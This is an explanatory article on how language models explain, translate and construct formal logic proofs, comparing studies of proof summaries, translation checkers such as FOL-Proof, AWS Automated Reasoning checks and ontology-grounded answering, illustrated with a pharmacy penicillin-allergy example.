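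The proofs came from three domains, with 50 from each:

| Domain | Intended reader | Steps per proof | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | tenth-grade student learning about cells | 4 to 29 | 17.5 |
| Recipes | sixth-grade student learning about allergens and diets | 11 to 63 | 20.5 |
| Drones | pilot monitoring an autonomous drone | 9 to 75 | 24.6 |

The biology and recipe proofs use EL and ALC, and the drone proofs use a rule language with time intervals. Nine models did the tasks. For comparison, two graduate students did them without AI tools.

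To compare the steps that students and models chose, Jobanputra and colleagues measured how far each step was from the conclusion, with 0 for the final step and 1 for the deepest. The students chose steps from all over the proof and averaged about 0.4. For drones, they averaged at least 0.5. Most models chose steps close to the conclusion, and three sometimes chose the conclusion itself.

In one drone proof, a damaged rotor and a loss of balance lead to a damage warning, then to a general warning, and then to "warning level 5". A human wrote that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest open model, wrote that a damage warning had triggered warning level 5, which is true but doesn't tell the pilot what happened to the drone.

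The same habit could mislead Anna. The last steps of her proof combine "p1 contains a penicillin" and "p1 is for someone allergic to penicillin" with axiom 3. A message based on these steps would tell her that she is allergic but leave out the recorded reaction, which is the one premise she may be able to correct.

Five people then rated texts by four of the models and by the students. The table shows average scores, where 5 is the best. Faithfulness means that the proof supports every statement in the text.

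| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Message: faithfulness | Message: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.00 | 4.24 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.00 | 4.44 | 3.62 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 3.86 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.54 |

A faithful message can still be uninformative. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the most faithful messages of the four models, but it scored lowest on whether they included the conclusion and a main reason. Some of its messages were very short, such as "Cell derivation from Mus musculus" (the house mouse).

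Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly called two classes "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one was a subclass of the other. This mistake could be dangerous in a pharmacy. A customer with a penicillin allergy who reads that amoxicillin and penicillin are equivalent might think that flucloxacillin, another penicillin, is safe because it isn't amoxicillin.

In a further study, a drone expert rated messages for 20 cases in which a model had picked steps near the conclusion. Three models averaged between 2.5 and 3.8 out of 5 for appropriateness, while Mistral-3.2-24B scored above 4. The weaker messages often mentioned the warning level but omitted a cause. Jobanputra and colleagues attribute the low scores to the choice of steps, but they report no ratings for drone messages based on deeper steps, so it is hard to tell how much that choice mattered.

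### Proofs or justifications as input

A model could also write its message directly from the justification, without intermediate steps. Jobanputra and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2026 extension, using GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B. Seven experts judged 120 pairs of messages.

| Domain | Message from proof better | Message from justification better | Tie or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
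| Biology | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

In Jobanputra and colleagues' examples, the proof led to a more general message. For a drone, the model given only the axioms produced the grid position of a rock, while the model given the proof produced a warning that the drone might crash into a rock ahead, which is more useful to a pilot.

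In biology, the message from the justification was that certain cells are a cancer cell line because they are immortal and model glioblastoma, a type of cancer. The message from the proof mentioned only "cancer models", probably because the later steps had replaced glioblastoma with the broader term.

Anna's alert resembles the biology example because the detail she needs is in an axiom and is missing from the later steps. A model given only the eight axioms might be more likely to mention her recorded reaction. But the experts judged which message was better, not which one helped readers understand more.

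All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the extension used two from the 2025 study. No results on this benchmark seem to have been published for the current leading models. They would probably confuse "equivalent" with "subclass" less often, but it is unknown whether they would also choose better steps, because that depends on what a particular reader needs as well as on logic.

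Software already checks simplified text in a related field, the analysis of rules that determine who may do what in a cloud system. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports that language models explain such rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The paper's tool has a language model simplify a formal description of the permitted requests, then measures how closely the result matches the original. If the match falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the formal version instead. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a rule change from 39% to 93%. The check wouldn't work on free prose, because software has to be able to interpret the simplified version.

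### A correct answer to a different question

Translation in the other direction can go wrong before the reasoner starts. Suppose a language model wrote the pharmacy's axioms from a guideline with the sentence "Patients with a confirmed reaction to penicillin are allergic to it." The pharmacy's vocabulary has no term for a confirmed reaction, so the model uses the nearest one:

HasRecordedReaction ⊑ PenicillinAllergic

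This is axiom 2. The proof of Anna's alert is the same as before and every step is valid, but the guideline doesn't support the alert because nobody confirmed her reaction. The system correctly worked out what follows from a recorded reaction, but the pharmacist needed to know what follows from a confirmed one. The guideline isn't part of the proof, so somebody has to compare the axiom with it to find the mistake.

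*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists other mistakes, such as dropping "for all", inventing a premise, or translating "like" and "likes" as two unrelated terms. If one axiom used PenicillinAllergic and another AllergicToPenicillin, the reasoner would not connect them, and the alert might never appear.

Queries can go wrong in the same way. If a pharmacist asks whether p2 is safe for Ben and the model translates this as "does Contraindicated(p2) follow?", a "no" from the reasoner means only that Contraindicated(p2) does not follow, so p2 could still be unsafe for Ben.

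Some sentences have no single correct translation. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which may or may not mean that they all read the same one. It cites audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

### How often translations fail

Clark and Katz had three small language models translate sentences into first-order logic, which is related to description logic but more expressive. On three standard sets of simple artificial sentences, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference. On a new set of longer sentences, only 692 of 3,000 matched. Another 1,288 were malformed, which software can detect immediately, and the remaining 1,020 were well-formed but different from the reference. The models have at most about seven billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence of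 how well the best current models would do.

A wrong translation may still give the expected answer. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 language-model translations that ran without errors and produced the same verdict as a reference translation. Of these, 260 were not logically equivalent to the reference. In a simple case, the translation has "less than" where the problem has "greater than", but each set of conditions can be satisfied, so the solver returns the same verdict for both.

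This was a test set, not a sample of everyday use, so 260 in 950 isn't a general error rate. The result still shows that correct results on known cases are weak evidence that a translation is correct. Axiom 2, for example, would pass every test that involved only customers with confirmed allergies or no record of a reaction.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check in which software translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The check can miss a mistake in the first translation if the later translations preserve it. For example, if the first translation turns "confirmed reaction" into HasRecordedReaction, the English version will say "recorded reaction", which translates into the same formula, so the check succeeds. A person who compared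 the two English sentences might notice the changed word.

Singh and colleagues instead trained a language model to judge translations directly. On 488 translations, the model scored a correct translation above an incorrect one about 95% of the time, compared with 58% for a round trip. Guessing would give 50%.

Clark and Katz's own checker, FOL-Proof, uses a hand-built grammar of English to find the possible readings of a sentence and a solver to test whether the translation is equivalent to one of them. It doesn't rely on a language model for its verdict, and it gives no verdict if the analysis is incomplete. It matches terms by spelling and word form, so it should reject HasRecordedReaction as a translation of "confirmed reaction".

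The next table shows the results when a reasoner answered questions using the translations. "Unchecked" means the software used the first translation that ran. "Checked" means it answered only if FOL-Proof had approved the question and every premise.

| Question set | Unchecked: correct, of all questions | Unchecked: correct, of those answered | Checked: correct, of all questions | Checked: correct, of those answered |
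|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

On ProofWriter, the checked system left about three quarters of the questions unanswered. The sentences in these sets are also much simpler than those in a clinical guideline, and Clark and Katz had to configure the checker for each set.

Even an approved translation may not be the intended one. FOL-Proof sometimes accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", because the grammar allows that reading. "Some patients do not tolerate penicillin" could then become "no patient tolerates penicillin".

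### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that combines translation by language models with formal checking. Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. The launch announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that the answers follow those rules. The documentation is more careful about what the guarantee covers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the process:

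1. The company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts rules and variables from it.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and the answer into values for those variables.
3. A solver checks the translated answer against the rules.

For example, under one rule, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible, and the chatbot says yes. The translation sets isFullTime to true and tenureMonths to 18, and the solver confirms that the employee is eligible.

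| Result | What the service returns with it |
|---|---|
| Valid | the rules that prove the claim, and a scenario in which it is true |
| Invalid | the rules that the claim violates |
| Satisfiable | one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false |
| Impossible | rules that conflict with the premises or with one another |
| Translation ambiguous | up to two competing translations and scenarios showing how they differ |

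The service returns the rules behind a valid claim, which resemble a justification, and two scenarios for a satisfiable claim, which resemble the two models that left open whether Ben's prescription was contraindicated. But it returns these to the company's application, not to the employee. For a valid claim, AWS recommends showing the chatbot's answer and logging the rules for audits, so the employee may never see the reasons. The service also doesn't block wrong answers, so the application has to decide what to do with them.

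The solver guarantees only that the result follows from the translated premises and the extracted rules. Users have to trust everything else, starting with the extraction of the rules. The service produces a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the supporting statements in the document and scores the rule's accuracy. An expert can review the report without reading logic. In the pharmacy, such a report could show axiom 2 next to the sentence about confirmed reactions, and a pharmacist would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

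AWS acknowledges that the translation of the conversation "may contain errors". If an employee mentions two years of service and the description of tenureMonths is vague, the models may fail to convert this to 24 months. If they entered 2 instead, the solver would reason correctly, but about someone who had worked there for two months. The service's confidence score measures how many of the models agree, so it is still 1.0, the maximum, if they all make the same mistake.

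The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the models couldn't translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may find this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but that only helps if somebody reads that part of the result.

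### Language models that write the proof

A language model can also construct the derivation itself, in place of the reasoner. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) gave models a conclusion and a shuffled list of axioms, half of them irrelevant. The models had to pick out the axioms the conclusion needs, trim each one to the relevant part, and derive the conclusion in steps, each of which software then checked.

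The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, wrote a completely correct derivation for just under 80% of 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT. Qwen3-32B did so for about 53%. Answers in the wrong format counted as failures. Both models did well on long chains of the form "every A is a B, every B is a C", but had more trouble when a conclusion depended on relations between classes, as the alert about Anna does.

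Irrelevant axioms made the task much harder. In a version without worked examples or a list of inference rules, o4-mini's rate of correct derivations fell from about 74% to 35% as irrelevant axioms rose from one to twenty per relevant axiom. Nearly all the axioms in SNOMED CT are irrelevant to any one conclusion drawn from it, so somebody would have to narrow them down before a model like this could start.

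Putting the axioms into English made little difference to how well o4-mini selected them. But the software could no longer check the derivation, because it can't interpret English steps. An English proof from a language model may therefore be correct but lack the guarantees of a formal proof.

Yang and colleagues also removed between one and four necessary axioms and asked whether the rest were enough. o4-mini did well at this, with an F1 score of about 0.93. It had more trouble identifying which of the remaining axioms were relevant, and its score for this fell by up to 38% as more axioms were removed. The task didn't include guessing the missing axioms, which NeurOWL does.

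A formal proof that passes a checker is as good as one from a reasoner, but it establishes only what follows from the axioms it lists. Suppose axiom 1 were missing from the pharmacy's knowledge base. A language model has learned in training that amoxicillin is a penicillin and might use this fact without listing it. A checker would reject that step, but a reader of an English proof would probably accept it because it is true.

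### Answers that cite a reasoner

Yang, Chen and Gao (2026), in *OA-RAG*, leave the logic to a reasoner and let a language model decide what to look up. The model first drafts an answer from its own knowledge. It can then look up a class in the ontology, ask the reasoner whether a statement follows, or request all classes that meet certain conditions. Finally, it writes an answer, cites the results it relied on and labels their support for the answer:

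- Entailed: the answer follows logically from the results.
- Supported: the answer is a reasonable inference from them, possibly with the model's own knowledge.
- Related: the results are relevant but don't settle the question.
- Unrelated: the results have nothing to do with the question.

One exam question describes a patient with severe liver damage after a blood transfusion and an operation under an inhaled anaesthetic. The model's draft answer was the breakdown of red blood cells. It then looked up "halothane hepatitis" in SNOMED CT, which lists the anaesthetic halothane as the cause, and changed its answer to the correct one, a side effect of the anaesthetic. The ontology supports only the link between halothane hepatitis and halothane, while the model itself inferred the diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and biopsy.

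The model also chooses the label, which Yang and colleagues state is no formal guarantee, but the label still helps predict whether an answer is right. On 6,781 medical questions, the version using Qwen3.5-9B was right in 94.9% of the answers it labelled "entailed", 82.1% of those it labelled "supported" and 72.1% of the rest. This may be partly because questions that SNOMED CT covers directly are easier. When an "entailed" answer is wrong, the error must be in the label, the ontology or the exam's answer key.

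Looking things up in the ontology raised the model's average across the medical exams only from 84.7% to 84.9%. It helped much more on open questions that the researchers had generated from the ontologies themselves, where accuracy rose from 9.2% to 62.0%. For medical questions like those in the exams, the main benefit is probably that a doctor can check the cited evidence.

The prompt also includes a reminder of the open-world assumption, so that the model doesn't treat the reasoner's "Not Entailed" as "false". A model that made this mistake could cite an accurate result from the reasoner and tell a pharmacist that a new drug isn't a penicillin, when the ontology just doesn't classify the drug yet.
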